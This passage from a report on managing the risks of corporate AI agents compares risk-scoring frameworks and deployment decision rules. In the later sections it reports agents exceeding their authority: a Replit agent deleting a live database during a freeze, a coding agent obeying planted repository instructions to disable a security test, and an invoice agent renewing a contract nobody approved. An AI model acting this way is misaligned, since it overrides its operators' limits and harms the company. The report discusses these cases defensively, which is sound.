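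GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, uses numerical scores to make a similar judgement in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025). A developer lists what an agent can do, such as run code or make business transactions. A shared register links each capability to known risks, and the developer rates each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. A risk counts as relevant only if it reaches the company's minimum on both scales. The developer must then adopt or adapt the safeguards that the register lists for each relevant risk, and assess what risk remains.

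For an imaginary research agent, this method cuts 38 possible risks to 10, which call for 17 safeguards. For an imaginary coding agent, it cuts 48 risks to 25. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the company with the coding agent set its minimum likelihood at 3 instead of 4. The number of relevant risks therefore depends on the company's caution as well as on the agent.

Requiring both minimums can also hide a rare disaster. Suppose a company sets each minimum at 3 and rates one risk per agent, with these invented ratings:

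| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A posts a sensitive summary to too many colleagues | 3 | 3 | Yes |
| B pays a refund that the customer isn't owed | 2 | 5 | No |
| C pays a large false invoice | 5 | 2 | No |

The method excludes C's risk as too unlikely, although it could do by far the most harm. The company would also rate other risks for C, so C would still have some safeguards. But a company using this method should add a rule that keeps every risk with the highest impact rating, however unlikely it seems.

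### Letting the highest rating decide

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, avoid that problem by letting a single high rating settle the result. They rate an agent 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions:

- its autonomy, the actions it can take, the scope of its decisions and the systems it can reach
- how many people a failure could affect, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether errors could build up over time
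- its memory and its control over other agents
- how sensitive its data is, whether it could do harm by combining data, and how data could leave

An agent is high risk if any rating is 3, or if its user is only an observer in Feng and colleagues' scheme. Otherwise, it is medium risk if any rating is 2. The published rules also set a cutoff of 1.5 between low and medium for the average rating, but this never changes the result. The average can't reach 1.5 unless at least one rating is 2 or more, and that rating already makes the agent medium or high risk.

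A is medium risk because it reads internal data, which rates 2. This assumes that its meetings don't cover legally protected information and that someone can step in. If either assumption were false, it would rate 3. B and C are both high risk because "full transaction execution authority" rates 3, whether the transaction is a $20 refund or a $40,000 invoice.

Liu and colleagues apply their own rubric differently. Their typical transaction agent, which handles purchases, payments and claims, scores only 1 for the actions it can take and is rated medium risk. If a company followed that example, A, B and C could all be rated medium. B and C would still share a tier, but it would change, so the company should decide how to interpret this dimension before scoring anything.

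The rule keeps a low average from hiding a serious danger. In one of the paper's examples, a tool that only advises people averages 1.42 but is high risk because it uses regulated data. However, the rule also puts many agents in the top tier. If each of the twelve ratings had an independent 10% chance of being 3, about 72% of agents would be high risk. Of the seven typical agents in the paper, four are high risk and three are medium. None is low risk, not even a code-completion tool whose suggestions have no effect until a developer accepts them.

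High-risk agents get safeguards such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and may need the board's approval. These requirements could easily cost more than a small refund agent saves. Liu and colleagues accept that critics may find the rule too restrictive, and mention a voice tool in Britain's National Health Service (NHS) that proved valuable despite its high-risk features. They reply that strictness leads to better innovation in the long run, but offer no supporting data.

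### Averaging the ratings

Satta Chiris and Mishra (2025), in *AURA*, score single actions, such as submitting a form, instead of whole agents. A language model, with help from a person where needed, rates the action from 0 to 1 on several dimensions and gives each dimension a weight. The score is the weighted average on a scale of 0 to 100:

score = 100 × (*u*₁*s*₁ + *u*₂*s*₂ + … + *u*ₙ*s*ₙ) / (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)

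Here *s* is the rating on a dimension and *u* is that dimension's weight. If the action takes place in several contexts, each rating is a weighted average across them. Under the paper's sample thresholds, software automatically approves actions that score below 30, applies safeguards to those between 30 and 60, and sends those above 60 to a person.

The ratings below are invented. They use the five dimensions from the paper's sample case, with equal weights, for A posting a summary, B paying a refund and C paying an invoice:

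| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversibility | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Cascading impact | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Privacy | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Consent | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Autonomy | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Score out of 100 | 18 | 50 | 50 |
| Variance | 0.026 | 0 | 0.168 |

B and C both score 50, although C has the highest possible rating on two dimensions. Only the variance distinguishes them. It measures how far the ratings lie from their average, so with equal weights C's variance is

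(0.5² + 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.4² + 0.3²) / 5 = 0.168

Satta Chiris and Mishra recommend checking which dimensions are responsible whenever the variance is high. This is sensible, because the variance does not identify them. An action with ratings of 0, 0, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.8 would have the same score and variance as C, but the danger would be to privacy, consent and autonomy. A reviewer therefore needs to see all five ratings.

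The weights matter as much as the ratings. If the company doubles the weights for reversibility and cascading impact, B's score stays at 50 but C's rises to 64, so a person must review the payment. Satta Chiris and Mishra suggest giving 50% of the weight to universal dimensions, 40% to those specific to the field and 10% to those specific to the action, but offer no evidence for these shares. In their sample case, an agent filling in a sign-up form scores 58, so it pauses to confirm the user's email address; at 60, the decision would have gone to a person.

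### Adding to a security score

Security teams already rate software flaws from 0 to 10 with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on software security, has adapted it for agents in a system called AIVSS. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 in March. It scores one security flaw at a time:

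AIVSS = (*B* + (10 − *B*) × (*F*/10) × *T*) × *M*

*B* is the flaw's CVSS score. *F* is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features of the agent that could make the flaw worse: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, memory, changing identities, work with other agents, and the ability to modify itself. *T* is 1 if attackers already exploit the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if an attack is only theoretical. *M* is 1 with weak safeguards or none, 0.83 with partial ones, and 0.67 with strong ones.

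In one of OWASP's examples, an attacker gradually changes the goal of an online assistant. The flaw has a low CVSS score of 2.1. With *F* at 6.5 and *T* at 0.97, the agent's features add 7.9 × 0.65 × 0.97, or about 5.0, and bring the total to 7.1, which is high. OWASP concludes that the company should restrict such an agent instead of concentrating on the flaw.

When *F* and *T* are high, the formula pushes every score toward the top of the scale. If *F* is 7.5 and *T* is 0.97, even a flaw with a CVSS score close to zero reaches about 7.3 without safeguards, so every flaw in that agent is rated high or critical. The ten flaws in OWASP's examples have CVSS scores from 2.1 to 9.4, but their final scores all lie between 7.1 and 10. Strong safeguards multiply the score by 0.67, which caps it at 6.7, so no flaw can be rated above medium, however much damage it could still do. OWASP describes the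 0.67 as provisional until companies report how well their safeguards work.

Suppose a hidden instruction can trick all three example agents. B and C each rate 1 for autonomy and natural-language control, and 0.5 for tools, context, unpredictability, opacity and memory, giving both an *F* of 4.5. With an invented CVSS score of 6.0, each scores 7.7, which is high. A reads nothing from outside the company, so the flaw is harder to exploit and its CVSS score is lower, at 4.0. With an *F* of 2.5, A scores 5.5, which is medium. No factor covers how much money an agent can move, so C again looks no worse than B.

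| System | What it scores | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDA | A use | Lower risk | Higher risk | Higher risk |
| GovTech | Each risk of an agent | Relevant | Not relevant | Not relevant |
| TrustX | An agent | Medium | High | High |
| AURA | An action | 18 (low) | 50 (medium) | 50 (medium) |
| AIVSS | A security flaw | 5.5 (medium) | 7.7 (high) | 7.7 (high) |

### Why arithmetic on ratings misleads

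Ratings such as 1, 2 and 3 are ordinal, which means that they give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Irreversible harm rates higher than partly reversible harm, but nobody has shown that it is exactly one unit worse, as averaging requires. An agent with ratings of 2, 2 and 2 averages 2, while one with 1, 1 and 3 averages about 1.7 and looks safer. If the top level were numbered 10 instead of 3, the order would be the same, but the second agent would average 4 and look twice as dangerous as the first.

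OWASP tells users not to average AIVSS scores and to treat a 9.4 and a 9.7 as equivalent, since both are critical. But the formula itself adds ten ordinal ratings as if every half point meant the same amount of danger.

Multiplying the ratings causes similar trouble. Suppose each step on a five-point likelihood scale means ten times the chance, starting at 1 in 100,000, and each step on the impact scale means ten times the loss, starting at $100. A risk with likelihood 1 and impact 5 has a product of 5 and an average loss of $10. A risk with likelihood 2 and impact 3 has a higher product, 6, but an average loss of only $1. On scales like these, the company should add the two ratings, because each step on either scale multiplies the average loss by ten. The sums are 6 and 5, which puts the risks in the right order.

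Many organisations avoid arithmetic by using a risk matrix, a table that assigns a risk level to each combination of likelihood and severity. People like these tables because they are simple, use traffic-light colours and seem to work with little data, according to *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021). In the best-known criticism, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Cox showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. A matrix can give very different risks the same rating, which Cox calls range compression, and can even rate a smaller risk above a larger one.

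Cox's most serious finding is that the matrix can reverse the ranking of hazards when the more severe ones are less frequent. For example, let frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, with anything above 0.5 counting as high. A hazard is low risk if both are low, and medium if exactly one is high. Suppose that frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. A hazard with severity 0.6 has frequency 0.15, so the matrix rates it medium, and its true risk (severity times frequency) is 0.09. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so the matrix rates it low, but its true risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example is a smaller risk than every low one, so the company would do better choosing at random than using the matrix.

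B and C resemble this case, since B's mistakes are frequent and small while C's are rare and large. But it is less clear how often the problem arises in practice. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) tested a matrix on twelve infections that blood transfusions can spread. The severe infections were generally the rare ones (correlation −0.81). The "low" category covered a thousandfold range of risk, which confirms the point about range compression. However, every infection in the medium category was a larger risk than every one in the low category. The reversal appeared only when they added invented infections that fitted the pattern in the data.

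This was a fairly easy test of the matrix because, after decades of blood screening, no infections fell in the two highest categories. Vatanpour and colleagues conclude that a matrix should inform decisions but not determine them. A company with many agents could apply this by using the score to decide how closely to examine each one, and estimates of actual losses to decide whether to deploy it.

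### Disagreement between raters

Two people can also give the same agent different ratings. Vatanpour and colleagues quote the international standard on risk assessment, which warns of "significant variation between raters" when people use a matrix. *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009), a blog post, cites research by Budescu, Broomell and Po in which people understood verbal descriptions of risk very differently even after reading guidelines on what the words meant.

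Khoo and colleagues rate the chance that a coding agent will delete a database at 4 out of 5, and explain that such failures have happened but are "relatively rare". Another rater could easily read "relatively rare" as a 2, which would put the risk below the company's minimum and remove the safeguards.

People also tend to avoid the ends of a scale. The same blog post cites an analysis by Hubbard in which 75% of the answers on five-point scales were 3 or 4. A review of 30 oil-industry papers in JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, lists this "centering bias" among the known faults of risk matrices. The bias matters for GovTech's method because the minimums in its examples are also 3 and 4. If most ratings fall there, a one-point difference between raters will often decide whether a risk gets any attention.

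### What the scores leave out

None of the five systems includes the agent's benefit in its score. IMDA tells deployers to weigh risk against benefit, but its factors cover only risk. An agent that saves the company a million dollars a year therefore gets the same score as a useless one with the same access. It is better to keep the benefit as a separate figure, in money where possible, and compare it with expected losses in the same unit. Subtracting a risk score from a benefit score would not work, because the two scores have no common unit.

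The scores also barely reflect how often an agent fails. None of the twelve TrustX dimensions covers error rate, so if a better model halves C's mistakes, C's tier stays the same. IMDA uses features such as autonomy and task complexity as signs that failure is likely, which is reasonable before testing. Once the company has test results, those are better evidence than a guess based on the agent's design.

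There is little evidence that any of these scores predict harm. Liu and colleagues describe their scores as illustrative, and Satta Chiris and Mishra present one sample case without measured results. Khoo and colleagues use two imaginary agents and leave empirical validation to future work. IMDA includes case studies from companies, including Dayos's sorting of its IT tickets. These show that companies can use the framework, but they don't test whether its factors predict losses. None of the documents reports a trial in which independent raters scored the same agents, or compares scores with later incidents.

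OWASP comes closest with a December 2025 survey, which it calls an "external validation signal". But the respondents were contributors to the project, and they ranked kinds of risk without testing the formula. They also placed the manipulation of an agent's goals among the three most severe risks, while the worked example of it has the lowest score of the ten. Each example covers only one scenario, so this mismatch doesn't prove the formula wrong, but it gives the formula little support.

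Cox noted in 2008, long before companies were scoring AI agents, that little research had rigorously tested whether risk matrices improve decisions. A company with enough agents could run a modest test by keeping the original scores and checking after a year whether the high-scoring agents caused more losses. It would have to account for the extra safeguards those agents received, since a high score may lead to safeguards that prevent any losses.

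### Making scores comparable

A company can still get useful scores from an imperfect system if it applies the system consistently. It should first decide what to score, and the best unit is usually one agent doing one job with a particular set of permissions over a fixed period, such as a year. A score for a single refund would leave out the thousands of others that B pays, and a score for "the refund model" would mix B with every other agent that runs on the same model.

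Raters then need examples of what each rating means. The NHS criteria that Vatanpour and colleagues adapted define an injury as low severity if it adds one to three days to a hospital stay, and as medium if it adds four to fifteen. Two nurses are more likely to agree on that than on whether an injury is "moderate". A company could define the impact of one failure in a similar way, with invented figures such as these:

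| Rating | Loss | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under $100 | A leaves a task out of a summary |
| 2 | $100 to $1,000 | B refunds a $300 order that the customer kept |
| 3 | $1,000 to $10,000 | C pays a $4,000 invoice twice |
| 4 | $10,000 to $100,000 | C pays a false invoice for $40,000 |
| 5 | Over $100,000 | C empties the account it pays from |

On this scale, B and C no longer look alike. Each level is ten times the one before it. If the likelihood scale works the same way, the company can add the two ratings and avoid the errors that multiplying them causes. Harm that is hard to price, such as revealing a colleague's illness, needs its own examples, because converting it to dollars would hide the disagreement.

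Two people should rate each agent separately, and at least one should not be on the team that wants to deploy it. If their ratings differ by more than one level, they should find out why. They may have imagined different failures, or one may know about a permission that the other missed. The company should record both ratings, since an average would hide the difference.

The share of agents on which two raters agree can be misleading when most agents fall into one category. If each rater calls 80% of agents high risk and the rest medium, they would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

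*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the raters agree on 70% of agents, kappa is (0.70 − 0.68) / 0.32, or about 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The raters would need clearer examples before anyone relied on their scores. This check is especially useful with TrustX, which puts so many agents in the top tier.

The company should also use the same scale to rate the people who do the work now. None of the five systems includes this human baseline, but without it a high score can reflect the risk of the job rather than any risk the agent adds. A clerk who pays invoices can also send $40,000 to a fraudster. If the clerk and C have the same impact rating, the company should compare how often each is deceived and how many payments each could make before anyone noticed, and check whether a single trick would work on every copy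 of C.

Each agent needs separate scores for inherent and residual risk, so that the company can see what its safeguards achieve. TrustX mixes the two. Human approval of every action lowers C's autonomy rating, but C remains high risk because it can still carry out transactions, so the overall result doesn't reflect the added approval. OWASP's multiplier does separate the effect of safeguards, and its default assumption that a safeguard gets no credit until someone has shown that it works is worth copying. The inherent score can determine how thorough the review should be, and the residual score can go to the person who decides on release.

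A central register keeps the scores together. IMDA warns of "agent sprawl", in which departments create agents that nobody manages centrally, and a company can't compare agents it doesn't know about. For each agent, the register could list the owner, the job, the model version, the tools and permissions, both scores, the names of the raters and the date. Khoo and colleagues suggest that developers fill in a simple form and that a central team audit it. The central team could then also notice when one department consistently scores its agents lower than others do.

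Scores go out of date as agents change. OWASP recommends rescoring an agent at regular reviews, and whenever its models, tools, memory or connections change or someone discovers a new kind of attack. Even a small change can require a new score. For example, if someone gives Agent A permission to email its summaries to clients, its mistakes can reach people outside the company. A new model may not change any of the agent's TrustX ratings, even if it changes how often the agent fails, so the register should also include the agent's latest measured failure rate.

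## Deciding whether the benefit justifies the risk

Once a company has estimated an agent's benefit and its possible losses in money, it can compare them to decide whether to deploy. The basic rule multiplies each possible loss by its probability and subtracts the total from the benefit:

expected net benefit per task = *B* − (*p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ)

*B* is the benefit per task over the best alternative, from the earlier formula. Each *p* is the probability of one kind of failure, and the matching *L* is the loss that failure causes. If the result is positive, the company gains on average by deploying the agent.

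The figures below are invented. C now handles only large, complicated invoices and saves a clerk about an hour and a half on each.

| | A (meeting summaries) | B (refunds) | C (supplier payments) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit per task | $4 | $8 | $60 |
| Ordinary failures | 2%, costing $20 each | 1%, costing $150 each | 0.5%, costing $2,000 each |
| Rare failure | None | None | 1 in 20,000, costing $1,000,000 |
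| Expected loss per task | $0.40 | $1.50 | $60 |
| Expected net benefit per task | $3.60 | $6.50 | $0 |

C's expected loss per task is $10 from ordinary failures and $50 from the rare one. Without the rare failure, C would gain $50 per task and be by far the best of the three. C gains $45 per task if the rare failure is ten times less likely, at 1 in 200,000, but loses $450 per task if it is ten times more likely, at 1 in 2,000.

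The decision about C therefore depends on the probability of the rare failure. C breaks even when that probability is ($60 − $10) / $1,000,000, or 1 in 20,000. The company can hardly measure a rate this low, since it would need about 60,000 runs without the failure to show that the rate is below the break-even point. Staff who know the payment system can instead discuss whether the real figure is likely to be higher or lower.

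The company also has to multiply the gain per task by the number of tasks. If B settles 20,000 refunds a year and A handles 500 meetings, the company gains $130,000 from B and only $1,800 from A.

### What the basic rule leaves out

A single best guess doesn't show how uncertain a probability is. Suppose the company thinks that 1 in 200,000, 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 2,000 are equally likely to be C's true rate. The middle rate gives a net benefit of zero, but the three results average to a loss of $135 per task, because the loss in the worst case is ten times the gain in the best case. If only the highest and lowest rates were possible, the company would have to be about 91% sure of the lower one to break even on average.

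A deployment can also make money on average while risking a loss that the company would not survive. If the chance of a $1,000,000 loss is 1 in 200,000 per invoice and there are 2,000 invoices a year, C gains $90,000 a year on average but has about a 1% chance of that loss each year, or nearly 10% over ten years. A large company could absorb the loss, but one with $500,000 in reserves could not.

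*When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by adding a charge for extreme losses. Under its rule, the benefit must cover the expected loss, the cost of safeguards and administration, and a charge proportional to CVaR, the average loss in the worst cases. The charge depends heavily on the period over which the company calculates CVaR. For a single task, every failure of A, B and C falls within the worst 5% of outcomes, so each agent's CVaR is exactly 20 times its expected loss and the company cannot use the charge to tell C apart from the others. Over a year, B and C both have an expected loss of $30,000, but the worst 5% of years cost about $34,000 on average for B and $230,000 for C.

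*Insuring Every Action* (2026) proposes a stricter approach for actions that nobody can undo. The company sets aside a reserve for each risk, as insurers do, and draws it from a fixed budget. If the company reserved the full possible loss and had only $500,000, it could not let its agent take an action that might lose $1,000,000, however unlikely the loss was.

Some losses fall on people who never agreed to the risk. When B wrongly refuses a refund, the customer may lose $150 and the company nothing. A company that counted only its own losses could value B at up to $8 per task instead of $6.50. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds in an economic model that firms adopt a new technology inefficiently when they do not bear all the damage it causes. Adding the customers' losses corrects the total, but the customers still bear those losses while the company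 gains. The company can compensate them and ask them beforehand what they would accept. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public* recommends that officials take explicit steps to involve the public, in addition to comparing costs and benefits.

Money cannot offset every harm. Savings elsewhere would not make it acceptable for B to refuse valid refunds more often to customers with foreign names. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) discusses such "protected values", which people refuse to trade against anything else. Expected-value reasoning assumes that people will accept a small enough risk of even a terrible outcome if the gain is large enough, but someone with a protected value rejects the trade at any probability.

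Treating such a harm as an infinite loss would rule out every agent with any chance of causing it, along with every human clerk. A more workable approach is to ban a particular practice, such as using a customer's name in a refund decision, and then test for unequal results. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) suggests that people may also want to keep some choices between competing values for themselves, even if an agent could make them. This objection to using an agent would hold even if the agent never made a mistake.

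The basic rule also compares deploying now with never deploying, so it leaves out the value of waiting. Suppose deploying C means dismissing a specialist team that the company could not rebuild. The company thinks there is a 95% chance that the rare failure has a probability of 1 in 200,000 and a 5% chance that its probability is 1 in 2,000. Deploying now gains $20.25 per task on average (0.95 × $45 − 0.05 × $450), so deployment passes the rule.

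But if a year of outside research would establish which rate is correct, the company should wait. Over five years at 2,000 invoices a year, deploying irreversibly today would gain $202,500 on average. Waiting a year, then deploying only if the rate turns out to be low, would gain an average of $342,000 (4 × 2,000 × 0.95 × $45). If the company could keep the team and withdraw C at any time, starting immediately would gain $382,500 on average and be the best choice, provided the company could survive the rare loss in the first year.

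### Other ways to decide

A company can set a fixed limit that no benefit outweighs. For example, it might refuse any agent that could lose more than $250,000 in one failure. This would exclude C at all three probabilities, even the one at which C gains $45 per task. To apply the limit, the company only needs to know how large the loss could be, not how likely it is. However, an agent that lost $240,000 every month would pass, so the company still needs to calculate the average.

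British safety regulators combine a fixed limit with a more flexible rule. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied* (Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues) describes three regions of risk. The highest risks are unacceptable, and the lowest are broadly acceptable. Those in between are tolerable only if the operator has made them "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, rules out an activity in the unacceptable region whatever the cost, unless someone can change it to reduce the risk (principles reproduced by the pipeline operators' association UKOPA, 2004).

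The legal test for the middle region comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, *Edwards v National Coal Board*, which HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* quotes. An owner must adopt a safeguard unless the sacrifice of money, time or trouble is grossly disproportionate to the risk it averts. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* expresses this as a ratio:

cost of the safeguard / benefit of the safeguard > disproportion factor

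If the ratio exceeds the factor, the safeguard is not worth adopting. HSE has no formula for the factor, but one of its divisions starts from 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high ones.

ALARP differs from the basic rule when a safeguard costs somewhat more than it saves. At 1 in 200,000, C's rare failure has an expected cost of $5 per task. A safeguard that prevented it entirely for $12 per task would fail the basic rule, since the company would spend $12 to save $5. ALARP with a factor of 3 would require the safeguard, because its cost is only 2.4 times the savings. C's net benefit would then fall from $45 to $38. HSE developed these factors for risks to life and health, so applying them to money is only an analogy, and it is most reasonable where the losses fall on outsiders.

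Precaution matters most when nobody knows the probability of harm. Kaivanto distinguishes three versions. Under the weak version, from the 1992 Rio Declaration, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. A company following it would limit C's payments now instead of waiting for a better estimate of the failure rate. The strong version, from a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin, puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The company would then have to show that C is safe, even if nobody could show that it was dangerous.

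The third version, which Kaivanto calls super-strong, blocks an activity until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur. No number of clean runs can show this, so the rule would never allow C to start, nor would it allow a clerk to pay invoices.

Kaivanto defends the weak version, which counts the loss from wrongly blocking something as well as the loss from wrongly allowing it. If one loss is far greater than the other, the decision is clear. In between, the best course is to wait and monitor, for instance through a trial of limited length and scale. Wrongly blocking C could forgo $45 per task and wrongly allowing it could lose $450, so precaution is reasonable unless the company has good evidence for the lower rate.

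### Low-risk tasks only, or case by case

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six cyber security agencies in all, favour something close to a fixed limit. In their May 2026 guidance, they tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Their best argument is that the failure rate is hard to know. Test results can change with small differences in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which the agencies say makes reliable validation "nearly impossible". If a company cannot estimate how likely a failure is, it can at least choose tasks where a failure would do little harm. The agencies present part of this caution as temporary, advising organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency until security practices, tests and standards mature.

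The advice is hard to apply because the agencies do not define "low-risk" or specify whether to judge the risk before or after safeguards. They also recommend human approval before high-impact actions, such as deleting critical records, which implies that some agents will be able to propose such actions. The agencies do not explain how much benefit an organisation should give up for greater safety.

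Singapore's IMDA tells organisations to assess each use's risk against its benefits, restrict what the agent can do, and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. In one of its case studies, Bank of Singapore, a private bank, uses agents to read customers' tax filings and property documents and draft a memo on where their wealth came from. The data is sensitive, so a strict reading of the agencies' advice would exclude this use. IMDA instead presents it as a good example of limiting risk, because the agents only extract, draft and check, and staff make every decision. The bank considers the use acceptable, but the case study gives no rate of errors or leaks to show whether it is right.

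IMDA's advice on OpenClaw is also stricter than its general approach might suggest. OpenClaw is an open-source personal assistant that launched with limited security controls, and IMDA advises against using it without further protection in critical systems, including those that handle sensitive data or payments.

The main weakness of IMDA's approach is the lack of a test for what is tolerable. A company that keeps the savings while its customers bear the losses may judge this poorly. The agencies' rule is less dependent on optimistic judgments, so it is the better default for a company that has no failure data and cannot limit its largest loss. IMDA's approach makes more sense when a company can limit that loss, because uncertainty about the probability of failure matters less if the company can absorb the worst outcome. C as described here does not limit its largest loss, although a payment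 cap or human approval could change that.

### Whether full autonomy is ever justified

Mitchell and colleagues want a permanent ban on fully autonomous agents, meaning those that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They argue that nobody could limit the harm from such an agent, because it might override human control, and they find "no clear benefit" to weigh against that harm. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people checked other warning systems and discovered the error.

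That example strongly supports human control over catastrophic decisions, but only weakly supports human control over refunds. It also depended on people having independent information to check, which someone approving an agent's payment may not have.

Mitchell and colleagues' position is narrower than their title suggests. C can choose its own steps, but people decide which tools it has, so it is not fully autonomous by the paper's definition. Mitchell and colleagues think semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance of risk and benefit, so their argument could allow C under some human control. The cyber agencies' advice, however, would exclude it.

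Feng and colleagues rate an agent's autonomy by the user's role, so C would be fully autonomous if it paid invoices without approval, even though it could not write code. Because they treat autonomy as a design choice, a company can compare the net benefit of giving the same agent different levels of autonomy. In a simple model from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is 78% when an action's expected harm is a third of the cost of reviewing it, and zero when the expected harm exceeds that cost.

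Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates to make the choice of autonomy level enforceable. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level of autonomy at which it may operate with particular tools in a particular environment. Adding a tool could invalidate the certificate. But Feng and colleagues recognise that people who approve many requests may stop reading them, in which case an agent certified as needing approval may be little safer than one that works alone. The certificate also doesn't cap how much money the agent can lose, because it limits only how independently the agent works.

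In practice, the two groups agree on much. Feng and colleagues also doubt that their highest level of autonomy is often wise. Mitchell and colleagues want people to keep some control even over a far more capable AI. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) takes a position between them, arguing that full autonomy is premature in complex real-world settings. Better evidence could eventually overcome that objection, but it would not satisfy someone who thinks on principle that people should keep control.

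In reply to Mitchell and colleagues, *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) argues that their concerns are genuine but do not rule out agents with a defined scope, verified credentials and a duty to act in their users' interests. This is a good defence of an agent like C, but it does not answer Mitchell and colleagues' objection to agents that can escape such limits, because it assumes that the limits hold.

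### The cost of too much caution

Critics of precaution have long argued that it also harms people. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2019), a think tank, warned that policies aimed at hypothetical worst cases would slow the adoption of AI. *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022) framed the issue as whether the default should be to require permission first or to allow innovation unless there is a reason to stop it. Eguiluz and Laukyte (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, reply that thoughtful regulation helps innovation by giving companies legal certainty and earning consumers' trust.

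The economist Joshua Gans makes a case for faster adoption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). Acemoglu and Lensman had concluded that society should adopt a risky technology gradually while it learns about the dangers. Gans points out that they assumed society can learn without using the technology. If some harms appear only in real use, delaying adoption postpones the benefits without helping society learn about those harms.

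Gans imagines a government choosing how much AI to adopt over two periods. Adoption brings a benefit *b* in each period, but there is a probability *q* that it also causes damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. Full adoption in the first period reveals whether the damage is real. If it is, and adoption is reversible, the government stops. The expected value of starting at full scale is

*b* − *qd* + *δ*(1 − *q*)*b*

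where *δ* is the value today of a dollar in the second period. Starting is worthwhile if this is positive, which requires

*q* < (1 + *δ*)*b* / (*d* + *δb*)

(Gans's draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but the expected value above gives a plus.)

Suppose the benefit is $100,000 per period, the possible damage is $400,000 and *δ* is 0.9. If the government considers only the first period, adoption is worthwhile only if the chance of damage is below 25%. If it also counts the value of what it learns, the threshold rises to about 39%. At a 30% chance, the government expects to lose $20,000 in the first period but gain $63,000 in the second, because it continues only if the technology proves harmless.

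If adoption is irreversible, the government has to live with any damage it discovers, so in the same example, starting at full scale is best only if the chance of damage is below about 15%. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that a pause is useful only if people can learn about the harms during it. A company that delays an agent should therefore decide what it will test in the meantime.

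Gans's argument applies well to B. Its errors are frequent and fairly small, and the company can compensate customers and withdraw the agent, so a few months of use would reveal a lot at a modest cost. The argument applies poorly to C, because the company could easily mistake a year of good luck for evidence that C is safe. If the rare failure has a probability of 1 in 2,000, C loses $450 per task on average, yet there is still about a 37% chance that a year's 2,000 invoices would pass without one. At 1 in 20,000, that chance is about 90%. If the failure did occur, it would cost the company $1,000,000.

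## Limiting what an agent can reach and do

Agent C's rare $1,000,000 failure can cancel out everything C saves, and the company can hardly measure how likely it is. But the company can limit how much C can lose. Limits can prevent a failure or make it less harmful, though they usually also make the agent less useful.

### Enforced limits and instructions

A company can tell an agent not to do something, or it can make the action impossible. The freeze on Lemkin's Replit project was only an instruction. If the agent had lost its access to the live database during the freeze, its command to delete the data would have failed.

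OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, describes a coding agent assigned to fix a bug. The code repository contains instructions to install an unapproved component and switch off a security test. The company could tell the agent to ignore such instructions, but the model might follow them anyway. OpenAI recommends that the repository block unsafe changes, and that the agent have permission to propose a fix but not to merge it into the main code. The agent may still waste time, but these limits stop the harm before it reaches the live product.

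Enforced limits only stop actions that somebody thought to cover. In another of the guide's examples, an invoice agent notices that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The supplier and the amount may both be within the agent's limits, but nobody authorised it to enter into a contract. A rule allowing it to pay only invoices with a matching purchase order would probably have blocked the renewal. Instructions are still useful for cases that no rule covers, but a company shouldn't rely on them where a failure would be expensive.

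Many guardrails combine the two. Software enforces the block, but a model decides what to block and can be wrong.

### What each limit prevents and costs

**Read-only access** keeps an agent from changing or deleting anything. An agent that checks whether systems are running can still do almost all of its work, but Agent B could no longer pay refunds. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks, since an agent can disclose whatever it reads. OpenAI warns that an update can add new actions to a connection that used to be read-only, so the company should review these actions before the agent can use them.

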